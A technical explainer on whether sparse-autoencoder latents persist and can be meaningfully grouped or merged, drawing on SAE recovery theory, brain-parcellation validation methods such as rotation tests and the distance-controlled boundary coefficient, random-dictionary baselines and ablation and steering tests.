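Their uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that meets the same kind of condition and reproduces every $f(x)$ exactly. Suppose the inputs are rich, meaning that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths. Then:

- No dictionary can manage with fewer than $K$ active latents on every input.
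- A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.
- A dictionary with $M$ latents and at most $K$ active must be the atoms themselves, apart from their order.

The richness condition rules out the "blue square" problem, in which one latent replaces the separate atoms for blueness and squareness. That can happen when both are either on or off, but a single direction cannot reproduce all the mixtures if their strengths vary independently. How far the theorem applies to real networks therefore depends on how freely their features vary. The theorem also does not rule out dictionaries with more than $M$ latents and $K$ or more active, so surplus latents could still differ between runs.

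Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, and they reconstruct imperfectly. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. For some constant $C$, a dictionary of width $m$ recovers every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

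The dictionary's error must be within a constant factor of the best possible, and it must have $K$ active latents. No atom can be one that almost always occurs with another. As the width $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so wider dictionaries keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the principle with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree without a sidewalk. They would then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so "tree" and "sidewalk" would have served just as well.

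The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the principle covers roughly the $\sqrt{m/C}$ most common atoms. Even with $C = 1$, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of width 4,096. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Another theorem extends the principle to hierarchies in which each parent has two children. It guarantees latents that fire on the same inputs as the parent and each child, again only for common families. Absorption does not undermine this result, partly because a child can be stronger than its parent. In the earlier example, the parent's latent activated less whenever the child was present. If the child can be much stronger than the parent, the same reduction would require a negative activation.

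### Testing the theory

If the theory is right, many latents in a narrow SAE should have matches in every wider one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained Top-K SAEs on about 90 million embeddings from Google's gemini-embedding-2 and a similar number from llama-embed-nemotron-8b, doubling the width at each step from 512 to 131,072. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and they allowed each latent only one partner per comparison.

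| Width | Matched in every wider SAE, Gemini | Matched in every wider SAE, Nemotron | Matched in a second SAE of the same width, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

At width 4,096, about 70% of latents had a match in all five wider dictionaries, which is strong evidence that widening a dictionary does not simply replace its latents with narrower ones. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At width 32,768, the Gemini latents were almost as likely to have matches in both wider SAEs as in a single SAE of the same width trained with another seed. Much of the turnover that people attribute to width may therefore come from retraining.

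The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data should share the atoms common to both datasets. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of width 16,384 on five collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in another SAE. For principal components computed from the same collections, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Some of the collections overlapped, which may have raised the higher figures. But the comparison with principal components shows that similar data alone don't guarantee similar directions.

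To test hierarchies, the team checked whether single latents could detect categories and their subcategories among word prefixes, places and species. On average, detection at every level was best at widths of 65,536 or 131,072. The widest Gemini SAE also contained many apparent hierarchies, such as one that went from food to potatoes to hash browns.

### The "a" latent that came back

One case seemed to show a split reversing itself. For 200,000 common English words, Peng and colleagues looked for the latent that best detected words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words in four groups on which the chosen latent fired:

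| Width | Active latents allowed | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words | "ah" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired in place of the general "a" latent on many words, and their directions included part of the "a" direction. At width 131,072, the general latent again fired on nearly all words starting with "a", alongside latents for the specific prefixes.

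Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available to a family of features. With one latent, the best option is for it to point mainly in the parent's direction and fire on the whole family. With two latents for a parent and two children, it is better for each latent to combine the parent with one child, so neither covers the whole family. With three, the parent and each child can have their own latent.

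But the wider SAEs also had more active latents. When the team allowed the narrower SAEs 128 active latents too, the "a" latent no longer disappeared. At least in this example, then, the low limit on active latents caused the loss. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low an L0 makes latents mix features. Retraining at the same width with a higher L0 is worthwhile before merging the children of a split, because the parent may return.

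However, raising L0 to 128 made latents less likely to persist in five of six comparisons with the original SAEs. At width 4,096, the Gemini persistence rate fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. A setting that restores a general latent can therefore make the dictionary as a whole less repeatable, so recurrence alone is not a safe way to choose L0.

### How both sets of results can be true

Peng et al. and Leask et al. agree more than their conclusions suggest. The 2,974 persistent Gemini latents at width 4,096 are 73% of that dictionary, but their counterparts make up only about 2% of the widest one. Most latents in a small dictionary can therefore persist in a larger one even when most of the larger one's latents are new. The two teams disagree about the combinations. Leask et al. take them as evidence that SAEs do not find atomic units, while Peng et al. think they would disappear in a larger dictionary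 with a suitable L0.

The two groups' SAEs also differed in sparsity. As Leask and colleagues widened their SAEs from 768 to 98,304 latents, the number of active latents (L0) rose only from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128. If the mixtures come from too few active latents, Leask's wide SAEs should contain more mixtures than Peng's.

The networks differ too. An embedding model summarizes a whole text, while the earlier studies used a language model's internal activations on individual tokens. Those activations may contain more features that are continuous or that always occur together. Peng and colleagues suggest language models' internal activations as a natural next test.

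A cosine threshold of 0.7 can also miss mixing, because a latent that points equally at two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.71 with each and would count as a match for either. A latent can also keep its direction but stop firing on many of its inputs. At width 2,048, the "a" latent still pointed mainly along the "a" direction, but it fired on fewer than half of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, the share of latents that persisted at width 4,096 was lower but still high, at 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

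The theory is consistent with the earlier result that an SAE with an L1 penalty and unlimited width would use one latent per input. A Top-K SAE with the right $k$ has no such penalty and gains nothing by using fewer than $k$ latents. The uniqueness theorem also excludes near-duplicate latents. The condition on $\gamma$, applied to the difference between two latents, limits their cosine to at most $1-\gamma^2$, so no dictionary in the comparison can divide a region into ever finer slices, though ordinary SAE training does not impose this limit.

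### A wrong number of regions can be stable

Brain mappers also check whether a map reappears in a second scan or a second group of people. A map that changes completely is of little use, but a map with an unsuitable number of regions can also reappear reliably.

A clustering result can be stable across samples even when it has the wrong number of clusters. Suppose the data form three tight groups of equal size on a line, at positions 0, 1 and 5. The best k-means solution with two clusters joins the groups at 0 and 1, and every large sample gives this same answer. If the three groups instead lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, any two could join, and small differences between samples decide which. Two is still the wrong number of clusters, but the result is now unstable.

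A clustering with too many clusters can also be stable. If the data has three groups and one is much wider than the others, a fourth cluster will always divide the wide group in the middle. With enough data, stability mainly shows that the method has one clearly best solution for the chosen number of clusters. K-means would likewise divide a smooth gradient at the same evenly spaced borders in every large sample.

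Brain scans give similar results. Hakonen, Dahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex*, scanned 30 people on several days and divided the auditory cortex into different numbers of networks. Reproducibility and the silhouette coefficient had local peaks at 4, 6 and 11 networks, so the team examined all three maps. Depending on the number of networks, 69% to 78% of a person's map agreed between two resting sessions, compared with 57% to 68% between different people. The maps clearly captured something specific to each person, but reproducibility did not single out one number of networks.

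Reproducibility can also favor maps that are too coarse. Ren, Guo and Guo (2019), in *A connectivity-based parcellation improved functional representation of the human cerebellum*, divided the cerebellum into 10 to 300 clusters. Reproducibility fell as the number of clusters rose, but maps with few clusters represented connectivity poorly and worked poorly for identifying the same person in a second brain scan.

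Part of the decline in reproducibility occurs because chance agreement falls as the number of clusters grows. Ren and colleagues compared which pairs of locations fell in the same cluster. If two maps assign locations at random to $n$ clusters of equal size, the expected Dice coefficient for these pairs is about $1/n$, or 0.1 for 10 clusters and 0.003 for 300. Chance agreement is higher if clusters must be connected. Narrow SAEs may have a similar advantage over wide ones, because their latents are more common and so recur more easily.

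The analogy to repeated brain scans is imperfect because a second scan measures the same tissue with new noise, whereas a second SAE can learn from exactly the same activations. Any disagreement between the SAEs then comes from the training procedure, and their agreement is not evidence about other kinds of text unless the data change too.

### Components that split in brain scans

A form of feature splitting also occurs in independent component analysis of brain imaging data. When researchers ask for more components, a brain network that was one component often becomes several. For example, a movement network may split into components for the hands and the face.

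The compression step before ICA can produce this effect on its own. Take two regions whose signals have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their shared variation has variance $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$, while the variation that distinguishes them has variance $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If the user keeps only a few dimensions, compression keeps the shared variation but discards the difference, so ICA returns one component that covers both. Keeping more dimensions preserves the difference, so ICA can separate the regions.

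Both results can repeat across scans. The number of components at which the split occurs depends on how much other signals in the brain vary, as well as on these two regions. A stable split therefore shows that the parts differ repeatably, but not that the whole network is no longer a useful unit.

The recovery principle describes units appearing in a similar order, with frequency in place of variance. But in ICA, a broad component that has split does not normally return when the number of components rises further. ICA has only as many components as dimensions, and the map of the whole network adds no dimension because it is the sum of the maps of its parts. An SAE has more latents than dimensions, so it can have latents for a parent and its children at once.

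### Setting up a recurrence test for latents

A useful test starts with several SAEs that differ only in their seed, because their agreement gives a baseline for judging changes in width. The next step is to vary the width twice, once with L0 fixed and once with L0 rising, since these two approaches had different effects on the "a" latent. Each comparison should cover both activations and decoder directions, and at least one should use different training text.

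The results could then guide a decision about merging, although nobody appears to have tested these readings as rules:

| What comes back | Suggested decision |
|---|---|
| The broad latent, while its children differ from seed to seed | Merge the children |
| The same children, with the same boundaries at greater widths | Keep them separate if the network also uses them differently |
| The broad latent together with its children | Keep two levels |
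| Different latents that span the same small subspace | Treat the subspace as the unit |
| The broad latent, but only after L0 rises | Use the retrained SAE instead of merging by hand |
| None of these | Train for longer; if the latents are rare, leave the question open |

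## Testing a grouping against chance

A group of latents can reappear in every training run and still fit together no better than an arbitrary group. Testing for this requires a score for the grouping and an estimate of the score expected by chance. That estimate is very important in brain mapping because even random maps score highly on the usual measures.

### Why random parcels score well

The simplest score is homogeneity. For a parcel with $n$ vertices, where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the profiles of vertices $i$ and $j$, it is the average correlation over all pairs:

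$$H = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} r_{ij}$$

A map's homogeneity is the average homogeneity of its parcels. The silhouette coefficient, defined earlier, also accounts for neighboring parcels. Here, the distance between two vertices is $1-r$.

Both scores count similarity that would exist without the parcel, because nearby points on the cortex behave alike wherever the borders are drawn. Zhi, King and colleagues (2022) showed this with artificial data in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance‐controlled boundary coefficient*. They smoothed random noise over the cortical surface and then placed hexagonal parcels at random. The data had no real borders, yet both scores were well above zero, and they rose as the number of parcels went from 42 to 1,002.

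Comparing a parcel only with its neighbors does not solve the problem, because vertices in the same parcel are still closer together, and therefore more alike, than vertices in adjacent parcels. In a random map with 162 parcels, two vertices in the same parcel were 14.5 mm apart on average, while two in adjacent parcels were 25.5 mm apart.

The other definition of homogeneity, the share of variance that the first principal component explains, favors small groups even without smoothness. In a group of $n$ members, the first component explains at least $1/n$ of the variance. A group of three latents therefore scores at least 33%, even if its members are unrelated.

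### Rotating the map at random

One remedy is to compare a map with randomly moved copies of itself. Myers and colleagues did this for their newborn map, following Gordon's method:

1. Expand each hemisphere into a sphere, with the parcels drawn on its surface.
2. Rotate the whole pattern of parcels by random amounts around three axes. Every parcel keeps its size, its shape and its position relative to the others, but now covers a different piece of cortex.
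3. Compute the average homogeneity of the moved parcels.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Report how far the real map lies above the random ones, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{H_{\text{real}} - \text{mean}(H_{\text{rotated}})}{\text{standard deviation}(H_{\text{rotated}})}$$

The newborn map had a z-score of 9.36. Its small parcels were the most homogeneous, but its large parcels did better when compared with rotated copies, because small parcels were homogeneous almost anywhere they were placed.

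Respected maps can also fail the test. On the newborn data, the adult maps by Schaefer and Gordon did no better than their rotated copies. Glasser's map did slightly better, with a z-score of 2.3. A grouping of latents from one network or layer might similarly fail on another, even if it scored well on the original.

Rotation puts some parcels on the medial wall, a part of the surface with no cortex and so no data. *A novel method for estimating connectivity‐based parcellation of the human brain* discards these parcels. *Fine-grained functional parcellation maps of the infant cerebral cortex* gives each one its average score from the rotations in which it landed elsewhere. *Parcellation influence on the connectivity‐based structure–function relationship in the human brain* instead draws entirely new random maps, which match the original in number of parcels but not in the parcels' individual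 sizes and shapes.

The z-score is also hard to compare between maps with different numbers of parcels. Suppose moving each parcel at random changes its homogeneity independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average change then has a standard deviation of 0.01 over 100 parcels and 0.005 over 400. The same real advantage of 0.02 therefore gives a z-score of 2 for a map with 100 parcels and 4 for a map with 400. A high z-score is good evidence that a map is better than chance, but it does not measure how much better.

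### Comparing pairs at equal distance

Zhi and colleagues remove the effect of distance from the score itself. Their distance-controlled boundary coefficient (DCBC) takes four steps:

1. Give each vertex a profile, such as its activity in a range of tasks.
2. Measure the distance along the cortex between the vertices in each pair, and sort the pairs into bins of nearly equal distance.
3. In each bin, subtract the average correlation of pairs that lie in different parcels from that of pairs in the same parcel.
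4. Average these differences, with more weight on bins that have plenty of both kinds of pair.

If bin $k$ has $n_w$ pairs within parcels and $n_b$ pairs across borders, its weight is proportional to

$$\frac{n_w\, n_b}{n_w + n_b}.$$

A bin with 100 pairs of each kind has 50 times the weight of a bin with 199 of one kind and 1 of the other. This weighting makes the result much less noisy, reducing its standard deviation by a factor of 2.8 when the bins were 1 mm wide.

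A random map should score zero however many parcels it has, so rotations are unnecessary. In the simulation with 1,002 random parcels, the plain difference between pairs within and across parcels was 0.544. Bins 2.5 mm wide reduced it to 0.009. A little bias remained because, even inside a bin, pairs within parcels are slightly closer together. Bins of 0.2 mm or less left no detectable bias but would contain few pairs, so Zhi and colleagues chose 1 mm bins for real data.

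The DCBC also handles gradients better than homogeneity does. K-means drew very homogeneous regions on the earlier strip of steadily changing cortex, but their DCBC would be exactly zero, because two points a given distance apart on that strip differ by the same amount whether or not a border lies between them. The DCBC is positive only when the signal changes faster across borders than elsewhere. This can happen without a sharp edge, for example when a border runs along the steepest part of an uneven gradient.

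### Scores for published maps

Zhi and colleagues scored 15 published maps on data from 24 people, who each spent about five hours in the scanner doing a wide range of tasks. The maps included one by Power and colleagues, based on resting scans, and the Desikan and Destrieux atlases, which follow the folds of the cortex.

| Map | Based on | Parcels or networks | DCBC on task data |
|---|---|---|---|
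| Power | Resting connectivity | 130 | 0.133 |
| Yeo, 7 networks | Resting connectivity | 7 | 0.127 |
| Yeo, 17 networks | Resting connectivity | 17 | 0.102 |
| Gordon | Resting connectivity | 333 | 0.088 |
| Glasser | Several kinds of measurement | 360 | 0.048 |
| Destrieux | Folds | 150 | 0.011 |
| Desikan | Folds | 70 | −0.022 |

The maps from resting scans did well even though the test used tasks, so their borders do not just reflect how brains behave at rest. Desikan's negative score means that pairs within its regions were less alike than pairs across its borders at the same distance. This is probably because a fold separates the area that controls movement from the one that processes touch, but activity during tasks divides both areas by body part, so the hand regions on either side of the fold belong together.

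The same effect probably lowered the score of Glasser's map, which has borders between areas with different tissue. Zhi and colleagues do not conclude that such maps are worse, and expect testing on anatomical data to change the ranking. A low score for a grouping of latents would likewise mean only that its borders do not show up in the chosen kind of similarity.

Schaefer's maps can be used to test the effect of the number of parcels directly, because one method produced them at ten resolutions, from 100 to 1,000 parcels. Homogeneity and the silhouette coefficient increased significantly over this range. The DCBC was highest at around 200 parcels, then declined slowly, and was no longer distinguishable from zero at 1,000. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the additional borders do not fall in consistent places across people. If so, finer borders could still exist in individual brains.

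Maps with small parcels put more weight on short distances, so comparing maps is fair only if the difference between pairs within and across borders is the same at every distance. In the task data, the difference grew with distance, which could give coarse maps a small advantage and explain part of the decline after 200. Zhi and colleagues compared only pairs less than 35 mm apart and judged the remaining bias to be small. They recommend plotting the difference at each distance before averaging, and using the same weights for every map if the difference varies a lot.

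### A matched comparison for latents

Rotation does not work for latents. The cortex covers most of its sphere, so a rotated parcel usually lands on other cortex. Latents are scattered thinly through a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a randomly rotated group of decoder directions would land where there are no latents to score. In a 512-dimensional space with 4,096 latents, the closest latent to each rotated direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16 with it.

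The DCBC is easier to adapt because it needs only pairs and a property to match them on. Nobody appears to have adapted it for latents, and the version below is an argument by analogy.

Firing rate is the first thing to match. If two unrelated latents are either on or off, and fire on fractions $p$ and $q$ of tokens, they fire together on a fraction $pq$, so their co-activation is $pq/\sqrt{pq} = \sqrt{pq}$. This is 0.1 if each fires on 10% of tokens and 0.001 if each fires on 0.1%. A group of common latents would therefore look more homogeneous than a group of rare ones even if neither group had any meaning.

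The second is decoder cosine. When two latents have close decoder directions, they pass nearly the same vector to later layers, so their effects will usually be similar whether or not the latents belong together. This resembles the similarity of neighboring points on the cortex.

The test would then go as follows:

1. Form the groups on one set of documents, for example by co-activation.
2. On other documents, measure a different kind of similarity between pairs of latents. One option is to add each latent's direction to the same inputs and correlate the changes in the output.
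3. Sort the pairs into bins by the firing rates of both latents and by their decoder cosine.
4. In each bin, subtract the average similarity of pairs in different groups from that of pairs in the same group.
5. Average the differences with the DCBC weights.
6. Repeat the procedure on SAEs trained with other seeds, and check whether the scores are consistently above zero.

The last step is needed because each latent appears in many pairs, so the thousands of pairs are not independent observations. Zhi and colleagues tested their scores across 24 people, and the closest equivalent to those people is a set of separately trained SAEs. If latents can belong to several groups, two latents can count as grouped together when they share at least one group.

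*The Geometry of Concepts* comes closest to this test. It groups latents into lobes by co-occurrence, then checks the lobes against decoder directions, which were not used to form them. In one check, a classifier learned to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction and was tested on unseen latents. Two such checks gave results 954 and 74 standard deviations above those from random directions.

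These figures rule out that co-occurrence and direction are unrelated, but random directions are a weak control. If co-occurrence falls smoothly as the angle between latents grows, a classifier could predict lobes even if their borders were arbitrary. A matched comparison would test whether two latents in the same lobe are more alike than two latents separated by the same angle but in different lobes.

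### An invented example

In this invented example, eight latents have the same firing rate, and their directions are evenly spaced along an arc, so the cosine between two latents depends only on how many steps apart they are. The similarity between their effects on the output falls by 0.1 per step, from 0.9 at one step to 0.3 at seven, so the latents form a gradient with no borders between groups.

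A second version has a real border in the middle, which lowers the similarity of any pair on opposite sides by 0.3.

| Grouping | Homogeneity, gradient | Matched difference, gradient | Homogeneity, real border | Matched difference, real border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of eight | 0.70 | – | 0.53 | – |
| Two groups of four | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Four groups of two | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

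Homogeneity is higher for the four small groups in both versions. Even the silhouette coefficient is fairly high on the gradient, at 0.54 for two groups of four. The matched difference is zero for every split of the gradient, because pairs the same number of steps apart are equally similar.

With the real border, the matched difference is highest for two groups. It drops for four groups because the two unnecessary borders dilute the effect of the real one. Only pairs one step apart occur both within and between groups of two. Four of these pairs lie within a group, with a similarity of 0.9. Three lie between groups, but only one of them crosses the real border, so their average similarity is $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8$.

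The single group of eight has no score because it has no pairs across a border. Scoring it would require other latents from the dictionary with similar firing rates and cosines. A score of zero doesn't settle whether to merge all eight, since the latents on a gradient may together form one multidimensional feature.

### Whether decoder cosine should stand in for distance

Physical distance along the cortex does not depend on the brain activity being tested. Decoder cosine, however, comes from the same training that produced the latents and their activations, so matching on it may remove part of the effect the test is meant to detect. If the network represents related concepts at small angles to each other, a small angle between two latents is itself evidence that they belong together.

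The difficulty is worst for clean splits. If a parent latent's three children keep the same direction, the pairs with a cosine near 1 may all lie within groups. Their bin then has a weight of zero because it has no pairs from different groups for comparison, so the test would provide no information about the latents that are the best candidates for a merge.

Latents can also be matched on other measures, such as the distance between the contexts in which they fire, which Cao and colleagues used. Neither context nor cosine is the right choice for every purpose. Matching on context would show whether latents in a group have more similar effects than other latents that fire in similar text, while matching on cosine shows whether the group adds anything to what can be learned from the directions alone.

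A reasonable compromise is to report the result twice, first matching only on firing rate and then on cosine as well. If the difference is positive when matching on firing rate alone but zero once cosine is added, the group's members are alike, but a simple cosine threshold might have worked just as well. If the difference is positive both times, the grouping captures something that cosine alone does not.

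### Grouping and testing on the same data

A matched comparison is still misleading if the groups are tested on the same data used to form them, a mistake called circular analysis. Suppose each of 1,000 locations gets a random number from a normal distribution, and someone divides the locations into those above and below the average. The two groups explain about 64% of the variance in these numbers. If every location then gets a new random number, the same groups explain almost none of the variance in the new numbers.

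Brain mappers therefore test maps on data that was not used to make them. Myers and colleagues made one map from each half of their main sample and tested it on the other half. At their preferred settings, the z-scores were still about 9 to 10. In *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth*, maps made from half of one baby's scans had an average z-score of 4.4 on the other half.

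Zhi and colleagues measured the effect of circularity by making maps from their own task data. They made one map from all 24 people and scored it on the same people, then made maps from 23 people and scored each on the person left out. The gap between the two scores is the unfair advantage a map gets from being scored on the people used to make it. Even with this advantage, the task maps did only about as well as some of the best maps from resting scans, so the resting maps scored close to the best possible on this dataset.

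Brain maps made for one person pose a similar problem, because they may fit that person's data well without being better maps. Thirion, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Should one go for individual- or group-level brain parcellations?*, asked whether the benefit carries over when an existing map is adapted to new people. They found a substantial benefit, but it varied a lot between brain systems.

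Separate datasets are not always independent. Han, Savalia and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Parcellation of the Cerebral Cortex Across the Human Adult Lifespan*, checked their maps on a second dataset, but 105 of its 222 people were also in the first, so the check covers new scans more than new people. Using a dataset to choose settings also makes it less independent. Myers and colleagues left half the cortex outside their parcels because this gave the best scores on outside datasets, then validated the final map on the same datasets. This probably made little difference, since maps with other settings also beat chance on them.

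For latents, the equivalent precaution is to split the text by document, because tokens from the same document are too similar for a random split of tokens to give independent halves. Researchers should also fix any threshold, number of groups or similarity measure before looking at the second half.

Using new documents removes agreement that comes from noise, but the effects of firing rate and angle are the same in both halves and will raise the score again, so matching is still necessary.

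Searching through many groups for the best one is another form of circularity. If someone scores 1,000 meaningless groups and the z-scores follow a normal distribution, the highest will be about 3.2 on average. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) corrects for this with single latents by comparing the largest difference across all latents with the largest across all latents in each of many shuffled versions of the data. The same correction would work for groups if the whole search is repeated on each shuffled version.

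### Random dictionaries

Even a grouping that passes these tests may score well because of properties that any large dictionary has. To test this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with random components. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could move each decoder direction only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction.

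The table shows the results for one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. The probes used either the best single latent or the best five to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news article. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a word, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
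|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Explanations of soft-frozen latents were nearly as accurate as those of fully trained ones (0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match trained ones and that current tests cannot confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

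"Match" is too strong a word for some of these results, and no single restricted version did well on everything. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent probes and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction that training selects, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

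The results for five latents are the most relevant to testing groups. In the table, the trained SAE's lead over every restricted version is larger with five latents than with one. Its lead over the soft-frozen version roughly doubles, from 0.062 to 0.126. This suggests that tests on groups may separate learned structure from chance better than tests on single latents, although each figure averages only three training runs. Korznikov and colleagues instead read the five-latent results as evidence that trained latents are not much more meaningful collectively than individually, because the best restricted SAE was only 3% to 8% behind.

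Their experiment on artificial data shows more directly that reconstruction is a poor measure of how many true features an SAE recovers. The data had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the Top-K version recovered 43%.

Training does produce useful directions in some settings. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used the decoder of a trained Top-K SAE as the starting point for classical dictionary learning. Its score for recovering the true factors began at 0.87, compared with 0.30 for a random dictionary, and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds, while the random dictionary took about 50. Both starting points led to the same final result, so the trained decoder only saved time.

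### Untrained networks

Training an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights tests what the network has learned, whereas a random dictionary tests what the SAE has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs this way on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge which marked tokens really activated the latent.

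In many cases, the explanations were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in small models than in large ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. When every token received fresh random noise as its input, accuracy fell almost to chance. Random networks seem able to reach similar accuracy to trained ones as long as each token always enters in the same form.

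In the random networks, though, latents in every layer tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, while later layers of the trained networks had latents that fired on a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured this range by the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is high when the activation is spread over many tokens. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, and they tested only one family of models.

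A latent that fires on a single token will fire in the same documents as latents for related tokens, even if the network has learned nothing. Latents for "def", "return" and "import" would form a convincing group for Python code because programmers use these words together. Co-activation over documents could therefore reflect patterns in the text that are mistaken for structure in the network.

To check whether groups reflect the text rather than what the network learned, one could train SAEs on a trained network and on a copy with random weights, form groups in both by the same method, and score both with the same matched comparison. If the scores are similar, the groups probably reflect the text. The similarity measure should not depend on how the network's output responds to a latent, because a random network's output is meaningless. Co-activation on held-out documents would at least be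 comparable in both networks.

A dictionary with a random decoder can be a second baseline, but only when pairs are matched on firing rate alone. Almost all of its directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so it has no close pairs to compare with those in a trained dictionary.

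## Testing a grouping by its effects and its use

A grouping of latents can beat chance and still be wrong for a particular purpose. In the earlier example, the latent for "they" and the latent for "he" and "she" belong together in a study of pronouns but not in a study of verb agreement. One can test whether a merge suits a purpose by changing the latents inside the network and measuring the relevant behavior.

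### Ablating members alone and together

As with base64, ablating a single latent can understate the importance of its whole family, because other latents may carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that the network may also recover it from another token. An experimenter should therefore ablate each member alone and then the whole group, at every token where the network might find the information. The comparison separates several cases:

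| Each member alone | Whole group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Large effect | The members back each other up |
| Moderate effects | About the sum of the single effects | The members contribute separately |
| One large effect, the rest near zero | About the same as that one member | Only one member matters for this behavior |
| Large effects in opposite directions | Little effect | The members cancel out, and the total hides both |

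Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran the group half of this test on Gemma-2-2B. For each of four tasks, they picked latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples and ablated them together at the last token of the prompt. As a control, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, with similar firing rates and strengths. They used only examples that the network had answered correctly. The results for a Top-K SAE with about 65,000 latents were:

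| Task | Latents ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Finding the label for a set of trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing rules about invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The comparison with random sets rules out the explanation that removing any nine highly active latents would ruin the task. But as Hoang and colleagues point out, the results do not show that every latent in a set is necessary. They also do not show whether the nine latents form one unit or several.

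*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) compares groups with single latents more directly. The researchers steered a model's answers to questions about countries by changing the country, the kind of fact, or both. Steering with whole groups of latents that fire together succeeded 96%, 93% and 90% of the time, respectively. Steering with only the latent whose ablation had changed the output most succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time.

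This is good evidence for treating the latents as a group, but slight evidence against replacing them with one latent. If the members were interchangeable, pushing one of them harder should work as well as pushing them all. A fair test would give the single latent the same total push as the group.

### Whether one member can replace another

A merged latent adds the same direction wherever any of its members would have fired. The most direct test of a merge is therefore to swap one member's direction for another's. With all decoder directions scaled to length one, and $F$ again standing for the rest of the network, swapping latent $i$ for latent $j$ changes the output by

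$$s_{ij}(x) = F\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i + f_i(x)\,d_j\big) - F(x).$$

Dividing this by the effect $e_i$ of removing latent $i$ altogether gives a ratio, with averages over the inputs on which latent $i$ is active:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\overline{\lVert s_{ij} \rVert^2}}{\overline{\lVert e_i \rVert^2}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the swap is harmless, and a ratio of 1 means that it does as much damage as removing the latent. If the output responds linearly and the two directions have effects of equal size with a cosine of $c$ between them, then $R_{ij} = 2(1-c)$. A cosine of 0.5 therefore gives a ratio of 1, and a ratio below 0.1 requires a cosine above 0.95.

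One could test a proposed merge by replacing $d_j$ with the merged latent's direction. To test the merge for one behavior, one could have $F$ return only the relevant quantity, such as the score of "is" minus the score of "are". Nobody appears to have tried this ratio as a rule for merging.

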